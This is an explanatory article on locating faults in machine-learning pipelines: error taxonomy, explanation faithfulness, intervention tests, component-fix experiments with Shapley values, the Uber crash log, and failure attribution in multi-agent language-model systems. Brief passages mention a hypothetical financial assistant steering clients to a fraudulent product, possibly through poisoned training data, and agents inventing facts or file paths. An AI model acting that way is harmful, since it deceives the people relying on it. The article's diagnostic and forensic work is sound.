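# Explanation interfaces for locating errors in machine-learning components during validation

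## Learned components, their faults and the interfaces that expose them

An explanation interface is a display or tool that lets an engineer inspect, query or change what part of a machine-learning system computes. Engineers use these interfaces when a system fails a test and they have to find out which part went wrong, on what kinds of input, and why. They need them because a system such as a self-driving car or a medical image reader often contains several trained models, and nobody wrote down the rules those models follow. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) counts 18 such models in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

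Suppose a car has just three learned components. A detector draws boxes around objects in camera images and gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A motion predictor uses the last few seconds of boxes to predict the objects' likely paths. A planner turns those paths into steering and braking. During a test drive, the car brakes hard on an empty road.

Each of the three models is a component, a separately identifiable part of a system with its own inputs and outputs. They form a pipeline because the output of one is the input of the next. The hard braking is a failure, which is wrong behaviour of the whole system that a tester can observe. It results from a fault, a defect in a component, its data or its specification that can cause wrong behaviour. Fault localisation is the work of narrowing the failure down to its cause. The test drive is part of validation,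 the gathering of evidence that a system does what its users and its setting require.

Most of this vocabulary is older than modern machine learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms for computing in general. It places an "error" between the fault and the failure, and defines it as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In the car, the error might be a "pedestrian" box where there is no one. Many such boxes have no effect a passenger could notice, for example when they appear on the verge, far from the lane. The fault behind them can lie dormant through months of dry weather. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording is apt because two engineers with the same logs can reasonably settle on different causes.

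### Where the fault may lie

The log from the drive shows a "pedestrian" box on a wet patch of road that reflected the low sun, but it doesn't show what caused the error.

The fault may be in the training data. If they include hardly any images of wet roads at sunset, the detector had too few examples to learn that a bright upright streak is not a person. Alternatively, the data may be fine and the detector itself defective. For example, an engineer may have shrunk the camera images to save computing time, and at that size a streak and a distant pedestrian give nearly the same pixels.

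Faults in how two components fit together are harder to spot. For example, the detector might give the box a confidence of 0.2, which is sensible for an ambiguous smudge, while the predictor treats every box as certain. Each component would still pass its own tests. Kästner and colleagues describe a similar fault in ordinary software, where two plugins for the blogging program WordPress work alone but conflict when combined. One acts on the text "[:weather:]" and the other turns ":]" into a smiley, so the weather tag is mangled if the smiley plugin runs first.

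The specification can also be wrong. If the wet patch were instead a plastic bag drifting over the lane, the detector could label it "debris" and the predictor could get its path right, but the planner would still brake because its requirements demand braking for any object in the lane. The code and data would be correct, but whoever wrote the requirement did not consider bags. Avižienis and colleagues also count this as a failure, because a system can meet a specification that describes its function badly.

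A team that guesses wrong among these may spend weeks photographing sunsets for the sake of a predictor that ignores confidence scores.

### Why ordinary debugging falls short

In conventional software, an engineer follows the values through the program until one is wrong, then reads the line that produced it. The detector's code is a long series of multiplications that run in much the same way for every image. It outputs "pedestrian" for a puddle because of the numbers set during training. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) lists other parts of a deep-learning system that hold its decision logic: the structure of the model, the dataset, the underlying framework, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers fix before training. A fault in any of them can leave the source code looking correct.

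Kästner and colleagues trace the difficulty to missing specifications, using tax software as a contrast. In tax software, separate modules compute income, compute deductions and write the return, and each output is either right or wrong for a given taxpayer. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was, the fault is in the income module. Repairing it should never make a return less correct, though it may uncover other bugs. Engineers expect a machine-learned detector, however, to be wrong sometimes. For some problems 99% accuracy is acceptable but not great, and for some hard ones 30% would be good. A single false pedestrian detection therefore doesn't prove that there is anything to fix. A better detector also doesn't guarantee a better car, because downstream models may have learned to compensate for the old detector's usual mistakes.

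They do not regard this as entirely new, since software engineers have always worked with vague or partly wrong specifications. For conventional code, though, engineers can in principle write a proper specification when they need one to assign blame. Nobody knows how to write one for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

An average error rate can hide a condition in which a component often fails. Suppose wet roads in low sun make up 1% of the test images, and the detector errs on half of those and on 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%, so its accuracy is about 99% even though it fails on half of the images of wet roads in low sun. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses the term "error slice" for a coherent subset of the data on which a model consistently underperforms. Within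 one true class, the error rate must be far higher on samples that have some attribute than on samples that lack it, as with the 50% and 0.5% in this example.

The choice of test images alone can change a detector's measured detection rate. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a frozen pedestrian detector found 4.5% of the annotated pedestrians in a random sample of driving images and 12.7% in a sample weighted towards risky conditions. The second sample contained more pedestrians and more frames in which the detector output at least one pedestrian. The detector still missed small and partly hidden pedestrians at high rates.

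Testing the components separately does not solve the problem. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) explains that a test of the detector alone misses errors in how the predictor uses its output, while a test of the whole car records the braking without showing which component caused it. The paper's method runs the system on an original image and an altered copy, such as one with fog added, and checks whether the two sets of outputs relate as they should. For example, fog may hide an object but should not create one. This removes the need for a correct answer to compare against. The paper warns that the first component to break such a rule is not necessarily at fault, because an earlier one may have gone subtly wrong without breaking any.

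In practice, much of the tracing is manual. Five of the seven teams in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) struggled with complex dependencies when they traced a fault to its cause. One practitioner recalled "a pretty busy two weeks" of searching for the cause of extra false alarms, which was a configuration change in data ingestion, several stages earlier in the pipeline. Lineage metadata records where each input feature came from and what transformed it, so engineers can trace an issue to the table or run that introduced it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this identifies the component responsible but not its effect on the model.

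### Four questions an interface can answer

Locating an error involves finding out which component failed, which inputs it fails on, what information it used, and what in its training data made it behave that way. In the case of the braking car, the detector might fail on wet roads in low sun because it responds to the bright streak and not to a human outline. It might have learned this from a batch of images in which annotators had marked reflections of people as people. An engineer who knows only that the detector failed still does not know which photographs to collect.

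*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a form that several of the tools share. For a given output, each tool assigns scores to parts of the input, examples in the training set, or internal parts of the model such as neurons and layers. Similar techniques also recur across these tools. An engineer can cover a patch of the image and watch the "pedestrian" score, delete a training image and retrain, or switch off a neuron. Covering a patch takes one more run of the model, but deletion takes a new training run for every suspect image, so researchers have developed many ways to approximate its result.

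Asking on which inputs a component fails is a different task, because it concerns many outputs at once. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) distinguishes two occasions on which experts need explanations: debugging, which concerns a particular case, such as one stop on one road, and validation, which concerns the model's general behaviour. A group of similar failures links the two, because it lets an engineer move from a failure at one puddle to a conclusion about wet roads.

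The number of questions an engineer can pursue depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an output), its gradients and the ability to train it further. The paper uses "grey-box" for access between these two, with a partial view of the model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) instead uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records around a model whose internals stay closed. Anyone signing a contract for grey-box access should ask which kind it covers.

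Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can correlate logs and replay the parts of the system it controls. The company that made the model can check for poisoned training data. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, so its conclusion is less certain. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier is in much the same position as the financial firm. It can establish that the detector fails on wet roads, but it needs the supplier's help to learn why.

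### Plausible, true and faithful explanations

Suppose the interface displays "Braked for a pedestrian" when the road was empty. The sentence is false, but it may still be a faithful explanation, one that reports what the model actually used. If so, it is what the engineer needs. Now suppose the interface displays "Braked early because the road was wet". The road was wet and caution on wet roads is sensible, so a passenger would probably accept this explanation. But if nothing in the pipeline used wetness to set the brakes, it does not help the engineer find the fault. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the point that even a plausible and objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion in another way.

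Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, gave driving videos to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video. In one example, they asked why the car was turning left when it was actually turning right. The model replied that the car was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic. This could hardly have been a faithful explanation of the car's behavior, since Video-LLaVA worked from the footage and had no access to whatever was driving the car.

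People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judges measure only plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though none of the highlights reflected what the model used. An engineer who used those highlights to repair the model would be working on the wrong thing.

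Jacovi and Goldberg also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable because every explanation simplifies, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

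### Testing an explanation

A plausible explanation is a hypothesis until someone tests it. An intervention test changes the suspected cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. An engineer who suspects the streak can paint it out of the image, leave the rest unchanged and run the detector again. If the explanation is right, the box should vanish, and pasting the streak into pictures of other empty roads should make boxes appear there. If neither happens, the explanation is doubtful.

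Researchers can also test an explanation of a model's internal computation by changing the features it identifies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of internal features suggested that the model computed "Texas" on the way to "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belonged to a more readable substitute trained to imitate the original model. However, the answer came from the original, so a badly misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that failed to appear.

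An explanation that passes a test may still be only weakly supported. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* for explanations that an experiment could refute, and they find that many interventions on internal features fall short of this standard. Changing a feature often shifts several behaviours at once. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several distinct features may also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the real cause.

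A failed test can mislead as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses networks with redundant pathways, where another cause takes over when researchers remove one. If the streak and a nearby bollard are each enough to produce a "pedestrian" box, the box remains after the engineer paints out the streak, and she wrongly rules the streak out. She would have to remove each one alone and then both together.

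The title of that paper recalls a brain scan from 2009 in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the machine-learning counterpart, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights had some success in telling positive film reviews from negative ones, although the model had learned nothing. This suggests an easy check for any explanation tool, which is to run it on a randomised copy of the network too and distrust any finding that looks just as good there.

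### When the modules merge

Engineers can inspect a pipeline at the interfaces between its components. Developers of self-driving cars have been removing these interfaces, or at least training across them. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving commands, and a single training process adjusts everything in between for that task.

There are good reasons to build cars this way. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that early errors in a pipeline carry forward to later stages and accumulate. Information is also lost between modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) observes that a detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the surrounding scene, which could have improved the decision. In the imaginary car, the camera image shows that the "pedestrian" shimmers and lies flat on the asphalt, but the predictor receives only coordinates, a label and a score.

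But if an end-to-end version of the same car made the same sudden stop, the engineer would have no box, label or predicted path to check, only the images, the brake command and a great many unlabeled activations. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists debugging, verification and safety guarantees among the resulting concerns. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company once used modules because that was "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values proved so hard to codify.

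Intermediate designs restore a place to look for faults, though sometimes only partly. Some end-to-end networks produce extra outputs for people to inspect, such as a map of the objects around the car. Understanding AI also points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which can run through several modules, and Waymo, for one, keeps modules that its engineers can test separately. But jointly trained modules may pass each other strings of numbers in a format learned during training, with no labels that a person could read. And an object map on a screen does not show that the brakes depend on it. To find out, an engineer would have to delete the false pedestrian from whatever the planner receives and see whether the car still stops.

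## Finding the faulty component by correcting its output

In a component fix, the engineer replaces one component's output with a corrected one, runs the rest of the system on it and measures how the final behaviour changes. For example, if a car brakes when its detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the engineer can delete that detection before it reaches the planner. If the car no longer brakes, the stop depended on the false detection. If it still brakes, there may be another fault downstream, or the planner may be reacting to something other than that detection.

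A person can make the correction by looking at the image and removing the box. In a simulator, the correction can come from ground truth, the record of what was on the road. Either way, the engineer learns how a better detector would change the car's behavior without having to build one.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that applies this idea to whole pipelines. People first rate the system's ordinary output on a set of test inputs. They then correct what one component produced for each input. The engineer passes the corrected output to the next component, runs the rest of the pipeline and asks people to rate the new results. To fix two components at once, the engineer has to work through them in pipeline order, because correcting one component, such as a detector, changes the next component's input and therefore the output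 that people have to check.

### Correcting an image-captioning system

The system in the study writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the image, each with a confidence score. A language model without access to the image turns the list into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate and correct the system's output on 1,000 images. Five workers scored each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it at least 4. Of the original captions, 57.8% were satisfactory.

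To correct the detector, workers added and removed objects and activities in its word lists, which raised the share of satisfactory captions to 68.0%. To correct the language model, they read captions without seeing the image and removed any that were clumsy or made no sense, which raised the share only to 59.3%. To correct the reranker, they looked at the image with the ten top-ranked captions and picked the best ones, which raised it to 73.6%. Correcting all three components raised it to 86.9%.

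The designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker. In fact the detector fix gained 10.2 percentage points and the reranker fix 15.8. (The paper also gives the gains from the three separate fixes as 18%, 3% and 27%, which are relative to the original 57.8%.)

These gains depend heavily on what each fix allowed people to do. The reranker comes last, so anyone who corrects it is choosing the final caption. The language model's fix was much narrower, because workers could delete its captions but not write new ones, and they checked only those that reached the reranker's top ten. For one photograph, the word "horse" was on the detector's list both before and after correction, but no caption described the scene because the language model assigned it too low a probability. The gain of 1.5 points therefore reflects the removal of bad captions. A language model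 that wrote better ones might produce a far larger gain, and Nushi and colleagues recommend pairing any work on the detector with a more capable language model.

Even a perfect reranker could not always choose a good caption, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found none among the ten. Since no one can guarantee a perfect reranker, the paper suggests applying only some of the human corrections to estimate what a better but still imperfect component would achieve.

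### Dividing the gain among the components

The three separate gains of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points sum to 27.5, while the joint gain is 29.1. The difference of 1.6 points is only 16 images, which might suggest, perhaps wrongly, that the components hardly affect one another.

The workers' average scores do not support that reading. The original captions averaged 3.517 out of 5. Fixing each component separately raised the average by 0.314, 0.055 and 0.456, which sum to 0.825, but fixing all three together raised it by only 0.747. The fixes seem to overlap on this measure but reinforce each other slightly on the other. A total can also look additive because reinforcement between one pair of components offsets a similar amount of overlap between another pair.

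The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint gain among the contributors while taking such effects into account. Imagine correcting the components one after another, in every possible order, and noting how much each adds when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is the average of those amounts. Write D, L and R for the detector, language model and reranker, and v for the gain from correcting whatever stands in the brackets. The detector's share is then:

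φ(D) = ⅓ v(D) + ⅙ [v(D,L) − v(L)] + ⅙ [v(D,R) − v(R)] + ⅓ [v(D,L,R) − v(L,R)]

The weights come from the six possible orders. The detector goes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after the language model and once after the reranker. The three components' shares always sum to the joint gain.

The formula requires results for all eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected components. Nushi and colleagues report five: no fix, each fix alone, and all three together. They don't report results for the three pairs of fixes, so the table uses two sets of invented numbers for these, both consistent with the published results.

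| Corrected components | Published gain (points) | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Language model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Detector and language model | not reported | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| Detector and reranker | not reported | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Language model and reranker | not reported | 17.3 | 17.3 |
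| All three | 29.1 | 29.1 | 29.1 |

In case A, correcting any two components together gains exactly the sum of their separate gains, and the language model's share of the joint gain is 2.0 points. In case B, correcting the detector and language model together gains more than the sum of their separate gains, while correcting the detector and reranker together gains less. The language model's share rises to 5.1 points, and the reranker's falls from 16.3 to 13.2. A manager deciding whether to hire someone to work on the language model would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

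Each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Five components need 32 runs of the test set, and the 18 models in Apollo would need 262,144. Researchers have run every combination for small systems. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes tests of all 16 combinations of four modules in a language-model agent, where each module used either the default version or a test model's version.

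Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five agent components by switching components on and off rather than correcting their output. On a question-answering benchmark with a small model, the planning component had a negative Shapley value, meaning that adding it lowered the score on average. The agent did better with access to tools alone than with all five components. Liu also found that a simple sum of separate effects accounted for about 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, and that adding pairwise interaction terms made predictions for held-out combinations worse. A team whose system behaves like this could learn a lot by testing only a fraction of the combinations, though it would not know in advance whether its system does.

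### Entangled components and fixes that backfire

Nushi and colleagues call components entangled when their influences on the result are so mixed that nobody can attribute an error to one of them alone. Their example is the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", for a picture with no blender in it. The detector listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57. The language model used the word in an odd sentence, which, as Kästner and colleagues point out, it ranked only 108th of its 500. The reranker still selected that sentence. Better output from any of the three components might have prevented the caption.

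When components are entangled, a good fix can appear to have no effect. If two neighbouring components both need repair, correcting either one alone may not improve the system, even though correcting both would improve it a lot.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) shows how correcting a component's output can mislead an engineer. Its agent invests in a synthetic market whose hidden state is one of bull, stagnation or crisis. One component guesses the state, a second uses that guess to generate scenarios of future returns, and a third chooses the portfolio. The guesses were poor, especially about crises. Yet giving the generator the true state had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility), which changed by 0.041, with an interval of ±0.153.

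This did not prove that the guessing was good enough, because the generator was discarding most of the information. Even when given the true state, it produced scenarios with only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. Replacing its scenarios with returns resampled from past periods in the same state raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.56 to 0.85. Alzahrani therefore records the null result for the guessing component as "unresolved". Although an improvement after a correction shows that the component was holding the system back, a null result may only mean that a later component failed to use the corrected output.

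Corrections can also make the system's output worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. For one image, the captioning system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". Workers removed "computer" from the detector's list because there was none in the image, and the remaining words, including "glasses", were passed to the language model with full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, although nobody was in the picture. The language model apparently assigned too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person.

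The totals show the same pattern. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The detector was already fairly precise about activities, and the language model often could not use the corrected ones sensibly, writing captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, compared with 68.0% for correcting both, so the most effective of these corrections left the detector's activity errors in place.

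These differences amount to only seven and eleven images, so another round of ratings might reverse them. However, an automatic score that compares captions with human-written ones shows the same pattern. It falls from 0.974 to 0.948 with activity fixes, and is slightly higher with object fixes alone than with both.

Removing the detector's wrong words brought the figure to 66.8%, while adding the words it missed brought it only to 58.5%. Most of the detector's mistakes were false detections, so the designers would gain more by making it stricter about which words it reports than by making it detect more of them.

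Engineers can't tell from these averages which kinds of images a fix helps with. To find out, they have to group failures by what they have in common, as Nushi and colleagues later did with a tool called Pandora.

### What the method costs and requires

Correcting all three components on the 1,000 images cost at most $1,850. Correcting the language model brought the smallest gain but cost the most, $900, because workers had to judge up to 10,000 captions for sense and up to 10,000 for fluency. The detector cost $450, the reranker $250 and rating the final captions another $250. At the same rates, testing the three missing pairs would have added about $1,250 for ratings and new reranking, plus the cost of judging any new captions. This would have been much less than the cost of spending months working on the wrong component.

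The method requires separable components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can read. People can read a list of words, but no crowdworker could say which number is wrong in the learned strings of numbers that jointly trained driving modules may exchange. Nushi and colleagues suggest that engineers can sometimes divide a system at points where the data are readable, even if the original design had no boundary there.

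Their method also covers only pipelines without loops. It doesn't cover agents that call the same language model repeatedly, which engineers debug instead by replaying a recorded run from a chosen step. Driving has a different kind of loop, because every change in speed alters what the cameras record next. An engineer can correct a component's output for one frame and check the planner's next command, but needs a simulator to learn how the rest of the drive would have gone.

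For some components, the log already contains the correct output. A motion predictor, for example, forecasts where an object will go, and a few seconds later the sensors record where it went. The engineer can feed that recorded path to the planner as a perfect prediction.

### What a crash log can settle

Without such experiments, engineers have only the record of what each component produced. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had labelled her and where it had predicted she would go.

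| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
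| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The log shows in detail how the error spread. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the typical goal of objects with its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they were stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

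The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. After that second, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash. By then it could not prevent the crash within its limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The human operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone.

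The log thus points to several possible faults: the unstable labels, the discarded positions, the failure to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the braking rules. The NTSB attributes the software's misprediction of her path to the first three together, but does not establish whether correcting any one of them would have been enough. It says that if the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it "might" have predicted a crossing from her observed speed. An experiment would be needed to determine whether it would have done so in time.

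The braking rules are a case of entanglement. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, then by the published rules the car would have sounded its alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier, but it would not have braked hard. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the crash was already unavoidable within the software's braking limit, and the other rule forbade hard braking merely to soften an impact. Engineers would have had to change both rules to make the car brake hard at that moment.

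The log also does not show why the labels were wrong. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it reports that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing midblock, which is a prediction fault rather than a labelling fault. The bicycle at her side may have confused the classifier, but a list of labels cannot confirm that. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those in the timeline. A communication delay also makes it unclear from the data whether the slowdown had started when the operator took the wheel.

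Uber did rerun the crash, feeding the recorded sensor data to a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the car would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and braked in time. But this version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and had new braking rules and other changes. In terms of the captioning study, Uber had measured the system with no fixes and with all of them, but not with only some of them.

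Volvo simulated the collision with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system turned on. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving. Assuming ideal sensors, Volvo calculated that the system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is strong evidence for leaving the backup on, but it does not help to find the fault in Uber's software.

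Correcting components one at a time could have distinguished between the possible software causes of the Uber crash. An engineer could rerun the software from that night with the label held at "pedestrian" from 5.2 seconds before impact, changing nothing else, and see when the car first plans to brake. A second run would keep the changing labels but retain the pedestrian's earlier positions. A third would give the planner the path she actually walked. A team deciding what to rebuild would need these runs, although the NTSB did not need them for its main findings, which concerned the distracted operator and Uber's poor management of safety risks.

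### Injecting noise and mapping causes

Correcting a component's output requires people or a simulator to supply the correct output. Chowdhury and D'Souza's method needs neither, because it compares outputs on an original image and an altered copy. For example, their rule for the detector in a rail-inspection system requires every box in the altered image to match one in the original, with the same label and at least 90% overlap.

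A run counts as failed if any component breaks its rule. A component's failure contribution is the fraction of failed runs in which it broke its rule. If 100 runs fail, and the detector breaks its rule in 80 of them and a classifier in 40, their failure contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. The last step scales the contributions to sum to one, which gives the detector two thirds of the blame.

The rail system consists of a detector and five classifiers that read details such as the limit on a speed sign. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. In the published results, the detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur. However, the scores do not sum to one for any kind of corruption, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

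The algorithm can also identify the wrong component as faulty, because it adds to a classifier's count whenever the classifier runs on only one of the two images. If fog keeps the detector from finding a speed sign, the sign classifier never runs on the foggy copy, and its count rises although it made no mistake. An engineer could resolve this with a component fix, by cutting the sign out of the foggy image, giving it to the classifier and checking whether the classifier still reads the limit.

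Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores measure correlation, and approximate causation only if the rules for each component are good enough. The method also finds components that are fragile under artificial noise, which may not be the ones that cause the failures users complain about. However, it can test thousands of images automatically, so it could sensibly be used to pick out the two or three components whose output is worth correcting by hand.

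A causal map could also narrow the search. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose drawing a graph of what produces what, inside a system and in the world around it. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and sends them offers. Features computed from customer activity logs go into a model that scores the risk of leaving, and the company uses the scores to choose whom to contact. If the offers suddenly change, the cause may be a failed data job, a new version of the model or a real change in customer behavior.

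To tell these apart, an engineer can model each step as it worked last week and as it works now. The engineer then combines old versions of some steps with new versions of others, and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the final output among the steps. This resembles a component fix with last week's behaviour as the correction, so nobody has to specify the right output. The method can explain why a system changed, but not a fault that was there all along, such as the detector's trouble with wet roads in low sun.

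Leest and colleagues propose the maps along with a research agenda, but have not yet evaluated the maps on a working system. They expect some searches to end without an answer. If the change traces back to customer activity and nothing on the map explains it, the cause may be an undetected fault in the data pipeline or an outside event missing from the map.

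## Finding the failing step in systems of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it choose actions such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results into the next call. Many systems combine several agents with different roles. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, for example, an orchestrator plans the work and instructs other agents that browse the web, read files and run code.

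When a run of a system of language-model agents fails, engineers search the transcript for the step that caused the failure and the agent that took it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Engineers look for a step because component fixes do not suit systems in which the same model may act dozens of times in a run.

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, describe a run in which Magentic-One had to look up the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3 it searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results. It searched again at step 21, also without success. The log contains the words "Error" and "file not found" at step 11, and a language model given the log attributed the failure to that step.

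### What counts as the failing step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most of this research uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, whose runs have up to 130 steps.

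Who&When labels each failed run with its earliest decisive error. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ(i,t) is the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. The pair (i,t) is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0. If several pairs qualify, the label is the one with the smallest t.

Three annotators read the logs and judged what would have happened in these corrected runs, without actually running them. The definition also assumes that every action after the correction is right. Taken literally, that would make the first mistake decisive, however minor, so the annotators had to decide which mistakes were serious. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

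Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return, the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent accepts it at step 7. The earliest decisive error is at step 5, but the point of no return is step 7, because the checker could still have prevented the failure by rejecting the fact. The choice of definition therefore affects whether an engineer repairs the agent that invented the fact or the one that accepted it.

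In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also look for the first unrecoverable failure. They describe a Who&When run in which the orchestrator recovered from the labelled mistake by switching to another agent and failed only later, after inventing a file path.

A single transcript cannot show that a failure was inevitable. A language model's output is partly random, so the same system in the same state may succeed on one run and fail on another. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a developer may not know whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance in sampling or a condition in the environment.

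### Estimating the point of no return

Rerunning the system can provide the missing evidence. Suppose an engineer suspects step 7. She reruns the system 20 times from its state just before that step, and 12 of the reruns succeed. She then reruns it 20 times from its state just after step 7, keeping the original action, and none succeeds.

The success rate has dropped from about 60% to about zero, so the original step 7 greatly reduced the chance of success. But the run might still have been recoverable. If the success rate after step 7 were p, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate after step 7 is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failures without a success.

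No number of reruns can establish that the chance of recovery is zero, so a team has to choose a threshold below which it will treat recovery as impossible. The team may also find that no single step caused the failure. If the success rate falls from 60% to 45%, 25% and then 10% over successive steps, each of those steps contributed.

The method also requires engineers to restore the system exactly, but they can't unsend an email, and a web page may have changed since the original run. The number of reruns is another obstacle, since 20 after every step of a 33-step run would total 660. Benchmark labels therefore come mostly from people reading transcripts, and researchers score attribution methods by how well the methods' answers match those labels.

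### Asking a language model to judge

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step labelled as the error. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled agent, and it is usually higher because a run has far fewer agents than steps. On the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, random guessing gets the step right 4% of the time and the agent right 12% of the time.

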